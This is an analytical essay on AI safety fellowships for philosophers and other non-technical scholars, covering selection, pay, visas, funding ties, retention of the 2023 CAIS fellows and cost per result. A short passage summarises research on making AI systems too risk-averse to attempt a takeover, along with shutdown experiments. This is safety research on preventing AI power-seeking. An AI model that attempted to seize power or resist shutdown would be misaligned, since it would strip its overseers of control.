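Low acceptance rates exaggerate the competition if the same people apply to every programme. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five programmes with 40 places each. Every programme accepts 4%, but together they have room for 20% of the applicants. Programmes certainly share some applicants. Of the 27 people listed in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*, at least six had already been through another programme in or close to the field. Bruna Avellar, a lawyer, came from Pivotal, and Dave Banerjee had experience of three others. Previous fellowships give assessors something familiar to judge, which puts a scholar applying from a history department at a disadvantage.

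None of the AI safety programmes in the table publishes acceptance rates by discipline, so outsiders can't tell whether philosophers are accepted less often than engineers. PIBBSS reported in general terms that philosophers and physicists applied in good numbers in 2022 but few legal or political theorists did, so that shortage, at least, began at the application stage.

### How programmes choose

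About 60 of PIBBSS's 121 applicants in 2022 reached a work trial, and about 40 got an interview. The written application stage therefore eliminated more people than the later stages combined. An assessor who doesn't know the applicant's field also has the least evidence for judging the application at that stage.

Assessors can judge past research by reading it, but if they don't understand it, they have to rely on the university's reputation or the number of papers. A legal historian who spent six years in archives on one book will look unproductive beside a machine learning student with ten co-authored papers. A publication about AI is also an unreliable sign of interest in the subject. When Daily Nous published figures on AI in the philosophy job market, a commenter called "adjunct US" advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications and return to their own subject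 once they had a job.

Universities have a similar problem. In *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge as you thought it was* (2026), Brian Leiter, who runs a widely read philosophy blog, expects "a lot of weak appointments" because so few philosophers have expertise in AI. The shortage also means few people can judge both the philosophy and the AI in an application.

A research proposal shows whether someone can turn an interest into a project, but it favours applicants who already know what AI safety researchers want. Assessors can also mistake an old idea for a new one. An engineer, for example, may like a proposal to treat an AI system's instructions as promises without knowing which objections philosophers have raised to similar ideas. BRAID made proposals easier for newcomers by letting them respond to a host's challenge. PIBBSS goes further by helping applicants develop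 a project during interviews.

A work trial lets a little-known scholar compete with someone from a famous department, but it rewards speed. Daniel Fogal, a philosopher who works on bioethics, told Wired that "the best philosophy tends to happen slowly", as Moneywise reports. A few hours' work on an unfamiliar problem reveals little about whether someone could spend a year finding the mistake in a widely accepted argument. PIBBSS lists no work trial in *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*, the call for its Cape Town cohort. It asks for a CV, a statement of 600 to 800 words and optional work samples, followed by interviews.

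Mentors who make the final choice can pick only from applicants who passed the earlier rounds. They may overlook scholars from fields they don't know, though some seek such scholars out. One mentor told Ammann and Nešić that much of the value of taking part in 2023 came from "exposure to nonstandard backgrounds and perspectives".

The obvious remedy is to have someone from the applicant's own field read the application. BRAID used academic peer review, and HAVI's reviewers separately assess a project's value to the humanities and its value to AI. Neither programme has compared its choices with those technical assessors would have made, so it is unclear how much difference this makes.

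### Terms, visas and programming

The doctoral student who asked CAIS about a second philosophy fellowship had been interested in the first but was unsure about taking seven months off from a PhD, which its full-time rule would have required.

The Center for AI Safety moved its 2026 programme to the American summer break, but has not reported whether more professors applied. The new dates help Europeans less, since many of their universities are still holding or marking exams in June.

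PIBBSS has better evidence for a different solution. Half of its 2023 fellowship was remote, so fellows had to be away from home for only about six weeks, plus the retreats. The typical fellow that year was a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc, more experienced than the first cohort. PIBBSS had also decided to accept fewer people without graduate-level research experience, so the timetable can't fully explain the difference, but it evidently didn't drive experienced researchers away. FIG's part-time model avoids almost all conflict with teaching but leaves too little time to finish a paper.

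Moving abroad is a further obstacle, particularly for scholars who need a visa. Anthropic won't sponsor visas for its conceptual fellows, and the Scottish AI Alliance noted that BRAID's first call was open only to researchers already based in Britain. Nobody knows how many scholars such rules exclude, because application figures don't include people who read the rules and decide not to apply. Research fellowships do attract international demand, as the Gulbenkian Foundation's 459 applications came from 65 countries.

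IAPS let its 2026 fellows work remotely but required them to attend a residency in Washington from 1 to 12 June, according to the listings site Opportunities for Africans. A scholar in Nairobi could spend about ten of the programme's twelve weeks at home but would still need permission to enter the United States. PIBBSS has instead added a programme in Cape Town, but its first fellows were not due to start until November 2026, so it is too early to say whether the location brought in people who couldn't have gone to London.

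Fully remote programmes avoid the visa problem, but fellows miss some benefits of being there in person. Ammann and Nešić thought the six weeks in Prague contributed significantly to the 2023 fellows' research and motivation. One fellow wrote most of a 70-plus-page paper there. PIBBSS provided housing, which removed one of the main costs of moving.

Programming requirements exclude many lawyers and philosophers from the companies' technical programmes. When Anthropic introduced its safety fellowship, it wanted every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author, and set aside about $10,000 per fellow per month for research costs. The money could pay people for their judgements as well as cover computing, so an experimental psychologist could have made good use of it, but a moral philosopher would have had much less to spend it on.

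Programmes without a formal coding test may still prefer people who can code. After 2022 fellows with little machine learning experience struggled on projects about current systems, PIBBSS planned to give that experience more weight when choosing people for those projects. This was reasonable, but it limits what newcomers can work on.

For its philosophy projects, FIG seeks "well-read generalists" with a record of good writing, as well as computer scientists and specialists in decision theory. This opens some projects to people who can't program, though others require machine learning experience. PIBBSS pairs senior researchers with engineers, which seems to have worked better, but the evidence comes from scientists.

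### Pay and the academic job market

PIBBSS pays at least $3,000 a month plus housing, and Anthropic pays at least $25,000. How much this difference matters to a scholar depends on their other options.

For many new philosophers, the alternative to a fellowship is no academic job at all. The philosopher Luciano Floridi told The Economist that departures from philosophy departments amounted to a "haemorrhaging". In *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (Leiter Reports, 2026), Leiter calls this "obviously nonsense", because there are still far more people with philosophy PhDs than jobs. A modest stipend may attract someone between posts more easily than a professor with a mortgage, who would have to give up much more to accept it.

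Philosophers who specialise in AI have better options. Lassiter, in *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, used a language model to search advertisements on PhilJobs, the main English-language site for philosophy posts. The share that mentioned AI or related terms rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Lassiter estimates the uncertainty in any one year at 10 to 15%, much smaller than the rise. Junior posts have made up more than half of the AI-related total since 2015. A three-month fellowship is less attractive than a tenure-track job, but it can help someone get one.

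Some philosophers resent the growth in AI jobs. When Lassiter's figures appeared on Daily Nous, a commenter called Michel thought there were more AI jobs that year than jobs in aesthetics over the previous ten years combined, and called this "really too bad". Another commenter compared AI to a Wal-Mart that drives small shops out of business. Programmes that recruit under these conditions will attract both people who love the subject and people who feel they have no choice, and selectors may not be able to tell them apart from a personal statement.

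Longview Philanthropy, which directs donors' money to causes such as AI risk, has tried to make fellowships more compatible with university employment. Its *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offers two forms of payment for research on whether AI systems could have experiences, a subject largely separate from safety. Scholars paid through a university receive $55,000 to $100,000 a year, a research budget worth another 10%, and the usual employee benefits. Those paid directly receive $80,000 to $125,000 but have to cover their own travel and health insurance. Payment through a university may therefore be worth almost as much as direct payment, and it keeps the scholar attached to a university. Longview's terms don't include figures on how many people this persuaded to apply.

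BRAID provides firmer evidence that university employment helps. It filled 17 placements with scholars who kept their university jobs, but this arrangement doesn't help scholars who don't have one.

### Distrust between AI ethics and AI safety

People who study discrimination or surveillance often suspect that AI safety researchers neglect present harms in favour of imagined ones. Safety researchers may think ethicists are ignoring the larger danger. Even the labels cause offence, because calling bias a "near-term" problem can suggest that the people who work on it are short-sighted, although bias is likely to be a problem for a long time.

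How a field defines itself affects who joins it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field's boundaries influence its research priorities and whose concerns its institutions include, and that this influence is stronger when journals, conferences and funders enforce those boundaries. An expert in discrimination law who reads a call about "catastrophic risks" will probably conclude that it is meant for someone else. That may be correct, but the same expert might know a lot about how to prove that an opaque system caused harm, which safety researchers also need to know.

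University hiring shows a related gap. Only about 14% of the AI-related job advertisements in Lassiter's data also mentioned philosophy of technology. This tradition draws on thinkers such as Martin Heidegger and Hannah Arendt and has long examined how technology shapes people's lives. Lassiter thinks neglecting it holds back work on AI. A commenter signing as "Student Philosopher" was more hopeful and urged specialists in other areas to apply anyway, saying that hiring committees often "only vaguely know what they want".

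In 2022 PIBBSS tried to bridge the divide by including two fellows who worked on the ethics of existing machine learning systems. Their work made up about a tenth of the fellowship's projects. PIBBSS hoped they would bring well-argued disagreement about AI risk as well as useful research. The organisers gave no separate results for these two, and later accounts of the fellowship don't suggest that ethicists began applying in large numbers. ERA tells fellows they need not adopt an official position, which may reassure sceptics who join but does little to persuade others to apply.

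The published evidence comes mainly from people with strong opinions. A survey of scholars who considered applying and chose not to would better show how many stayed away because of the quarrel, but no programme appears to have published one.

### Effective altruism and company money

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritise preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement, recommended the grant behind CAIS's philosophy fellowship, and CAIS and PIBBSS both discussed their programmes on the movement's main forum.

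Some scholars object to effective altruism's way of thinking as well as its money. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that scrutinises automated systems, says the movement has "a narrow view of human reason" drawn from economics and decision theory. The philosopher Alice Crary also criticises its dependence on mainstream economics in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026), and warns that even honest attempts to do good can go wrong. An anthropologist who agrees with them may expect, and with some reason, that assessors will favour people who reason in probabilities, since many of the philosophers in these programmes work on decision theory.

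But the association doesn't keep all outsiders away. Six of PIBBSS's 20 fellows in 2022 had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and another ten knew of it but had not taken part in technical discussions. CAIS also recruited philosophers who went on to criticise the standard arguments for catastrophe. These examples don't show how many others decided not to apply after seeing the funder's name.

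Company money raises a related worry about reputation. In July 2026, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) presented an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. About 170 people had signed by then. O'Connor and Callender compared the danger to the tobacco industry's influence on science, and listed Open Philanthropy among the private funders whose arrival had not led philosophers to develop proper disclosure rules. O'Connor told Science that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the previous five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026).

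Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, replied on Daily Nous that he did not object to disclosure but asked whether journals might later refuse to review industry-connected work. Callender answered that the letter's only request was transparency, though he thought cutting ties was justified in special cases such as tobacco. Patrick Lin, who also has industry ties, signed the letter but worried about having to report every conference trip. In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, Victor Kumar supports disclosure but fears that colleagues could use it to identify people and punish them informally.

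Kumar's fear matters most for scholars without permanent jobs. A postdoc considering Anthropic's fellowship can't know how a hiring committee will regard it in five years. Clear disclosure rules could make the decision easier by showing what the profession accepts, or harder if committees count every disclosure against the applicant. It is too early to know which effect will be stronger. An editor at The Journal of Philosophy said the journal would consider the proposal.

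The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, sets stricter terms for its doctoral fellowships because it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. Fellows must acknowledge its view that moving to a company that is racing to build superhuman AI, and not pushing for strong binding regulation, is "a net negative for humanity", and must accept a condition about taking such jobs. These terms may attract students who distrust the companies, but they will put off those who hope to work on safety inside one.

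Advertising more widely is a less drastic remedy. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 call appeared on a media law site at the University of North Carolina, where legal scholars with no connection to effective altruism could see it. Public funding removes the association with the movement altogether. BRAID, which is publicly funded, has recruited sociologists, designers and specialists in digital culture, who are rare in the safety programmes. But it also offered them subjects they already studied, so the funding source may have had little to do with their decision to join.

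## Keeping scholars in the field after the programme ends

Scholars who finish a fellowship may never work on AI safety again. How often this happens depends on which of three outcomes count as staying in the field. A former fellow may make AI safety research their main work. They may return to a philosophy or law department and write about some of the field's questions for colleagues who had never considered them. Or they may take a job at an AI company or in policy.

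A programme's record can look good or bad depending on what its organisers count as staying in the field. The Center for AI Safety, for example, promised its 2026 fellows "institutional space to pivot research agendas toward AI", which an economist can do without changing employer. Company and policy jobs are harder to judge. Lisa Miracchi Titus, once a tenured associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania, works on AI policy at Meta, according to readers' comments on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)*. Whether such a move helps AI safety depends on the person's work at the company, which outsiders mostly can't see.

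### Where the 2023 philosophy fellows went

The 2023 CAIS cohort is the best small dataset on retention because all the fellows were philosophers and they finished three years ago. The centre named ten of them in its news list and has pages for two more, Frank Hong and Harry Lloyd, so there were at least twelve.

The table lists fellows under "AI safety" if the latest description of their research centres on AI safety. It lists them under "philosophy" if they have an academic place in philosophy and have shown some sign of working on AI since August 2023, when the fellowship ended. Anyone who fits both descriptions goes under "AI safety". Papers from the fellowship don't count, because a journal can publish them long after the author has moved on.

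| Fellow | In 2023 | Latest known position | Sign of later work on AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Postdoc, Oxford | Postdoc, MIT | Shutdown experiments and work on risk-averse AI, 2026 | AI safety |
| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong | Research on AI safety and on laws for advanced AI | AI safety |
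| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich | Postdoc, Oxford | Survey of AI safety for philosophers, 2025 | Philosophy |
| Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers–Newark | Same, as of 2023 | The same survey | Philosophy |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford | PhD student, Stanford | Research on interpretability | Philosophy |
| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | Same, as of 2023 | Paper with Harding on what AI models can do | Philosophy |
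| Frank Hong | New PhD, University of Southern California | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong | Post in a group for the philosophy of AI | Philosophy |
| Robert Long | New PhD, New York University | Head of a nonprofit on AI welfare | AI welfare | Related field |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale | Not established | Not established | Unclassified |
| Mitchell Barrington, J. Dmitri Gallow and Nicholas Laskowski | Not established | Not established | Not established | Unclassified |

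By this rule, two fellows stayed in AI safety research, five took its questions back into philosophy, and none is known to have moved to an AI company or a policy job. Long falls outside all three groups because AI welfare is largely a separate subject from safety. The other four may well still work on AI safety, so between two and six of the twelve (17% to 50%) stayed in the strict sense. That range is too wide to show whether the fellowship was good at keeping people.

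Two of the classifications are debatable. Simon Goldstein's Lawfare page lists AI safety first among his subjects, but his Forethought page puts more weight on economic and legal institutions and includes the welfare and rights of AI systems. A stricter classification would put him in the philosophy group. Jacqueline Harding could move from the philosophy group to the safety group because, according to her MINT Lab page, her main research uses ideas from cognitive science to engage with interpretability, which many people consider safety research.

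Much of the evidence is also old or undated. Clear evidence of work on AI in 2025 or 2026 exists only for Thornley, D'Alessandro, Kirk-Giannini and Long. Hong's entry on the staff page of the AI&Humanity Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, still describes him as a CAIS fellow, so he may have left the lab since it was written. People who keep working on AI are easier to trace because AI research groups publish their biographies, so the four untraced fellows are more likely than the other eight to have changed subject.

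### How much the fellows changed direction

Goldstein moved furthest from his earlier work. He wrote his dissertation on dynamic semantics, a theory of how sentences change what listeners take for granted, and worked on philosophical logic before turning to AI. He was already an associate professor when he joined CAIS, so changing subjects was less risky for him than for a graduate student.

Long hardly changed direction. *Robert Long*, published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), records that he had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute during his doctorate and spent the fellowship on AI sentience. He would probably be working on AI sentience today even without CAIS.

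Thornley is somewhere in between. The papers from before the fellowship listed in the University of Oxford's *Elliott Thornley* are all in ethics, mostly on how to compare futures with different numbers of people. That subject is closely linked to preventing human extinction, and so to AI safety. After the fellowship, Thornley announced that his work would "mostly be about AI" from then on, and it has been.

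His recent research goes beyond shutdown. In June 2026 he and the philosopher William MacAskill published "Risk-Averse AIs", which appears in *Elliott Thornley* from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*, the basic idea is that trying to seize power would be an enormous gamble for an AI system, so a system that dislikes risk would find the attempt less attractive. Thornley draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that slight caution about small bets becomes extreme caution about large ones. If someone maximises expected utility and, however rich they are, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Thornley therefore thinks developers could find a level of caution that leaves a well-behaved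 agent bold enough to be useful but makes a badly behaved one too timid to attempt a takeover.

In July, Thornley posted about "tie training", which teaches a model to be indifferent between some pairs of options. Learning that two options are equally good gives a model more information than learning that one is better, because the value of one then fixes the value of the other, whereas a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. He hopes this extra information will help models pursue the right goals in unfamiliar situations.

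Thornley is a very clear case of retention. But he is still a postdoc, as he was in 2023, and postdoctoral posts are temporary.

### What academic careers reward

Philosophers hiring for permanent academic jobs look mainly at work in philosophy journals. A forum post that changes how engineers design a test may do little for its author's application. A fellow who hopes to return to a university therefore has to write for both philosophers and engineers, or choose between them.

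Some CAIS fellows waited less time than D'Alessandro for a journal to publish their work. *AI & Society* published two papers by fellows in the summer of 2023, and *Inquiry* published Sharadin's that August, according to the Center for AI Safety's news list. Fellows could publish quickly if they chose the right journal, but a hiring committee may be more impressed by a paper in a slower one.

Delay also harms some papers more than others. Thornley's theorems apply to any agent with certain preferences, so a new model doesn't make them out of date. The argument by Harding and three colleagues that language models cannot replace human research participants is more likely to become out of date, because it depends partly on what the models can do. If scholars respond by choosing questions that will still be relevant after a year of peer review, they will tend to avoid questions about current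 systems, which are often the ones engineers most want answered.

Departments are starting to reward some of this work. The American Philosophical Association gave its AI2050 Prize for early-career researchers to Raphaël Millière, an associate professor at Oxford whose research includes interpretability and alignment. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, the judges praised his detailed knowledge of how language models are trained and his contribution to "deep normative issues". Philosophers can cite a prize from their professional association in job applications without having to explain alignment.

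Having colleagues who work on AI probably also helps. Three of the twelve CAIS fellows, Goldstein, Sharadin and Hong, have held posts at the University of Hong Kong, though Sharadin was there before the fellowship. The university's AI&Humanity Lab has advertised two-year postdoctoral posts and four-year doctoral fellowships in the philosophy of AI. Former fellows there can show drafts to colleagues nearby, which they couldn't do in a department with no interest in AI.

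### Grant proposals that cross disciplines

Scholars who return to a university usually need grants, and proposals that mix distant fields are less likely to get them. The best-known evidence comes from *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, *Nature*, 2016), an analysis of all 18,476 proposals, successful and unsuccessful, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme covers every academic field, including the humanities.

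Applicants had to describe their project by choosing from 1,238 codes for fields of research and giving a percentage to each code they chose. Bromham and colleagues, who are biologists, treated these codes like species on an evolutionary tree. They scored each proposal from 0, for a project in one field, to 1, for an even mixture of fields as far apart as possible. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. A project split evenly between philosophy and computer science would score higher than a philosophy project with a little computing.

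Their fitted curve gives the chance of funding as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

where d is the proposal's score. For a project in a single field, this comes to about 20.5%. For the most interdisciplinary project possible, it is about 14.7%, or more than a quarter lower. If a scholar applied three times and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one success would fall from about 50% to 38%.

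Bromham and colleagues found that nearly all fields did worse as proposals became more interdisciplinary. This counts against the explanation that some fields have low success rates and lower the success of any project that includes them, because those fields should then gain from mixing with others. The pattern also held after they accounted for the type of university and the number of lead researchers. Proposals with more lead researchers did slightly better, so team size does not explain the penalty.

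The study cannot show whether reviewers were unfair, because Bromham and colleagues had no independent measure of proposal quality. Reviewers may have misjudged proposals that were partly outside their expertise, and LSE Blogs' *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, a response to the study, suggests inadequate peer review as a possible cause. But Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that interdisciplinary proposals may be less focused, or worse on average. Better reviewers would help only if poor reviewing contributed to the lower funding rate.

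The result also may not carry over fully to AI safety, because it describes one country's public funding more than a decade ago, before AI became a priority for research councils. Charities that fund AI safety often look for unusual combinations of skills, so their applicants may face no such penalty. Some philosophers of AI have also won public money. MINT Lab's *William D'Alessandro* describes his Oxford post as a Marie Skłodowska-Curie/UKRI fellowship, so a public scheme supported him after CAIS. The penalty is most likely to affect a former fellow who asks an ordinary panel to fund a joint project with an engineer.

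### Jobs in the philosophy of AI

A permanent job would make retention much less dependent on grants. By Lassiter's count, the share of advertised philosophy posts that mention AI rose to 16% in 2025, which suggests that such jobs are becoming easier to find. The data on appointments are less encouraging. PhilJobs' *Appointments in Philosophy* lists new junior posts along with each person's specialisms. Of 74 people whose appointments appeared between late March and mid-September 2026, five (about 7%) named the philosophy or ethics of AI. Three of the five became lecturers or assistant professors, and the other two took research fellowships.

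The two percentages measure different things. An advertisement may list AI as one of several welcome specialisms, and the department may then hire someone who works on another subject. PhilJobs also relies on people to report appointments, and at least two relevant ones from that spring are not among the 74. LSE's *Staff news* (2026) announced that Tom Sterkenburg would become an assistant professor with a focus on AI, and the University of Iowa (2026) published a message from a philosopher of mind and AI who was moving to San José State. The true share is therefore probably above 7%, but the advertisements are a poor guide to how many AI specialists departments hire.

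None of these seven people gave AI safety as a specialism. Sterkenburg is interested in the methods of machine learning, and the philosopher at San José State is interested in minds and consciousness. A department that wants somebody to teach the ethics of AI might hire a former safety fellow, but it might prefer an expert on privacy or discrimination. The growth in jobs does more to keep philosophers working on AI in general than on preventing catastrophe. It doesn't help lawyers or sociologists, whose job markets these figures don't cover.

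Applicants don't seem to think the problem is over. In a comment on an October 2026 article, a reader signing as "despondent" said they were "deeply concerned every single day" by how few jobs on PhilJobs were for people working on AI. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but a rising share of advertisements does little to reassure someone who can apply for only a handful of jobs.

### Money after the fellowship

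A fellowship of three to eight months is usually too short for a scholar to publish a journal paper and then use it to find a job. Some scholars need another year or two of support, and PIBBSS's affiliate posts provide only part of that.

The digital sentience fellowships that Longview Philanthropy ran with two other funders last longer, at one to two years. Fellows have to show after the first year that they still meet the requirements. The programme invited both recent graduates and senior researchers. It was designed mainly for computer scientists, neuroscientists and others in technical fields, but it also considered exceptional legal scholars and applied social scientists. It did not list philosophy as an eligible discipline, although philosophers have written about consciousness for centuries. Applicants also had to show promise as researchers, so a publication from an earlier fellowship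 would have helped them.

Longview asked applicants what they would do if turned down, including where else they might find money and how likely they were to get it. Other programmes could ask the same question to learn how much difference their funding makes. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate how much they need the money, but a funder could later check what the rejected applicants did.

Two new university groups offer philosophers a more obvious next step. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported that the London School of Economics had received $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group, led by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas. The group will focus on the largest problems that very powerful AI could cause and on basic questions about value and rational choice. The University of Toronto has started an Artificial Consciousness Initiative under Andrew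 Lee. It mainly studies whether AI systems could have experiences, but also covers the safety risks of more capable AI. Both groups were hiring postdocs in October 2026.

These groups share funders with the fellowships. Good Ventures funds the LSE group and also funded the 2023 CAIS philosophy fellowship, while Longview supports both the Toronto initiative and the sentience fellowships. A philosopher could therefore move from CAIS to LSE and still depend on the same foundation. If Good Ventures stopped funding philosophy, philosophers could lose both this way into the field and one of the best ways to stay in it.

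Funders sometimes change their plans. The Navigation Fund, one of Longview's partners in the sentience fellowships, has since transferred that work to the Astera Institute. Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* says that the institute will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, which has run since 2021. The institute gives no date for reopening.

The institute has not said that it is short of money. The pause affects engineers more than non-technical scholars because two of the three fellowships on its page were for technical researchers. The third paid doctoral students to study AI governance between the United States and China, which suits a political scientist or a lawyer. A student who hoped to apply this autumn now has to find another funder or thesis topic, and one who changes topic may not come back to AI for years.

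## Comparing the designs: cost, mentoring, output and the strength of the evidence

A funder deciding whether to renew a fellowship needs to know what the money achieved, but these programmes are hard to compare because they differ in almost every respect.

| Programme | Time and place | Pay or award | Mentoring | Disciplines | Expected output | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS, 2022 | 12 weeks; two retreats, optional office in Prague | $3,000 a month | 1.4 fellows per mentor | Natural sciences, philosophy, some social science | Research project in any form | Organisers' estimates; mentor survey |
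| PIBBSS, 2023 | 3 months; half remote, half in Prague | Not established | One or two fellows per mentor; a handful had none | Similar, plus law | Three reports and a talk | Project list; survey comments |
| CAIS philosophy, 2023 | January to August, full-time, in person | $60,000, student fees, housing stipend | No individual mentors advertised | Philosophy | Papers, with public drafts halfway | Paper counts; partial list |
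| CAIS AI and Society, 2026 | 12 weeks, San Francisco | $25,000, travel, meals | No individual mentors advertised | Economics, law, international relations | Substantial interim result | None yet |
| GovAI, winter 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time, London | £11,000 | Weekly meeting with a supervisor | Mixed | Article, report, opinion piece or blog post | Project summaries; jobs after a year |
| ERA, 2023 | 8 weeks; Cambridge, some remote | Not established | Not established | Mixed | Research project | Satisfaction scores; organisers' lessons |
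| FIG, 2025 | 12 weeks at 5–10 hours a week, mostly online | Not established | Varies by project lead | Philosophy, policy, technical | Set by the project lead | None in its description |
| BRAID, 2024 | 12 or 18 months with a host | About £141,000 on average | A host instead of a mentor | Mainly arts and humanities | Agreed with the host | Individual reports |
| HAVI joint grants, 2026 | 1–3 years | $100,000–$800,000 per team | Ideally leaders from both fields | Humanities and AI | Research on two paired questions | None yet |
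| Anthropic conceptual, 2027 | 4 months, San Francisco by default | $100,000–$167,000 | A mentor for each fellow | Philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy, law | Tests and training tasks for Claude | Not started |

### Choices that organisers face

Philosophers made up about a quarter of PIBBSS's 2022 cohort and all of CAIS's 2023 cohort. CAIS's fellows had six drafts online within six months, whereas most of PIBBSS's first fellows were still working towards publishable results when the next year's call went out. CAIS's fellowship was limited to one discipline, but it also lasted more than twice as long, paid nearly three times as much per month and had fellows post drafts halfway through. Any of these could explain the difference.

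A programme that mixes disciplines can produce results its organisers weren't looking for. PIBBSS wanted insights from brains, ant colonies and markets, but one of its best results came from Gabriel Weil's work on tort law. A philosophy fellowship would have had no place for him. PIBBSS also counted three to five lasting collaborations among its first fellows and mentors, which publication totals would not include. A single-discipline programme is probably better for organisers who already know which questions they want answered, and a mixed one for those who don't.

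Weil and Elliott Thornley, the best-documented successes, both pursued their own questions instead of a mentor's. But they were experienced researchers, and PIBBSS found in 2022 that fellows with little research experience had a harder time and needed more structure. Working on a mentor's project provides that structure but requires many mentors. GovAI expected about 100 fellows in 2026, who would need 70 mentors at PIBBSS's ratio of 14 mentors to 20 fellows. After its first year, PIBBSS considered having other fellows and junior AI researchers, who are easier to find, give some of the feedback.

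GovAI lets fellows choose their projects. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) notes that some worked on topics entirely new to them while others extended earlier work. Knowing which group did better would be useful, especially for scholars who have only three months.

Three months was enough for Weil, who already knew tort law and mainly had to learn about AI. Thornley needed longer and posted his three theorems two months after the fellowship ended. Oonagh Murphy's policy for Arts Council England took nine months to reach the board. Short fellowships seem to suit people who can apply what they already know, and longer ones people who have to develop a new theory or persuade an institution to change.

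Choosing between papers and quick public drafts is easier, because fellows can do both. CAIS's fellows posted drafts and then sent them to journals. PIBBSS's three compulsory reports in 2023 had a similar purpose. Ammann and Nešić believed the reports increased the amount and quality of readable work, though one of the 18 fellows still submitted nothing in writing. Unlike reports to organisers, public drafts attract outside criticism, and they cost almost nothing. The main exception is work that could be dangerous to publish, which was one of the reasons PIBBSS gave for the missing output of 2022.

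### What each result cost

PIBBSS paid its 20 fellows $3,000 a month in 2022. If we treat the 12 weeks as three months, the stipends came to:

20 × $3,000 × 3 = $180,000

The organisers thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 people, so the stipends cost, for each of them:

$180,000 ÷ 12 = $15,000

If half of the 12 would have entered the field anyway, the programme changed the direction of only six:

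$180,000 ÷ 6 = $30,000

If three-quarters would have entered anyway, the figure would be $60,000. Nobody knows the right fraction, and the result depends heavily on it.

These sums leave out the two retreats, the Prague office, travel, accommodation and staff. The 2023 fellowship needed the equivalent of about one and a half full-time organisers. If these costs were as large as the stipends, every figure above would double. The sums also leave out mentors' time. If each of the 14 mentors gave two hours a week for 12 weeks, that would be 336 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work by an experienced safety researcher.

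For CAIS, the obvious calculation is to divide Open Philanthropy's grant by the eighteen papers that CAIS first reported:

$1,433,000 ÷ 18 = about $79,600

Both numbers are doubtful. The grant also paid for a workshop and competition prizes. Counting only stipends avoids this problem, and a dozen fellows at the advertised $60,000 would have received $720,000. But that total leaves out student fees, housing, speakers and staff.

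The number of papers the Center for AI Safety claims has also grown, from 21 in its newsletter *AISN #28* (December 2023) to more than 25 by 2026. Only ten are easy to trace to journals.

| Cost per paper | 10 traced papers | 18 papers | 21 papers | 25 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant ($1,433,000) | $143,300 | $79,600 | $68,200 | $57,300 |
| Stipends only ($720,000) | $72,000 | $40,000 | $34,300 | $28,800 |

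The highest figure is about five times the lowest, although all eight are for the same fellowship. Some of the 21 papers were about the moral status of AI agents, so the cost per paper on safety in the strict sense would be higher. But the calculation leaves out three workshops that CAIS started at philosophy conferences and a special issue that received more than 30 submissions. If the aim was to interest other philosophers in AI safety, those submissions may matter as much as the fellows' own papers.

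BRAID's average comes from the £2.4 million that the University of Edinburgh announced for 17 fellowships:

£2,400,000 ÷ 17 = about £141,000

This is about £11,800 a month over 12 months, or £7,800 over 18. Research grants to British universities usually contribute to overheads as well as the scholar's time, so these figures aren't salaries. The average excludes anything the hosts spent on staff time and the cost of running BRAID. It also doesn't measure what a placement achieved, since a fellow whose host ignored every recommendation would count the same as Murphy.

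These figures can't be ranked because PIBBSS's is stipends per person influenced, CAIS's is the grant per paper, and BRAID's is the average award. The costs per fellow aren't comparable either. PIBBSS's $9,000 covers only a three-month stipend, CAIS's figure of about $119,000 includes prizes for other people, and BRAID's £141,000 pays for up to 18 months of an employed academic's research. A fair ranking would need the full cost of each programme and a common measure of success. Averages also wouldn't show whether one important paper was worth more than the rest of a cohort's work combined.

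### Organisers as judges of their own programmes

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined what 17 programmes publish about their effects. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. The 17 include PIBBSS, ERA and Anthropic's safety fellowship, and several programmes mainly for engineers. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. None had said before a cohort started how it would measure success. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

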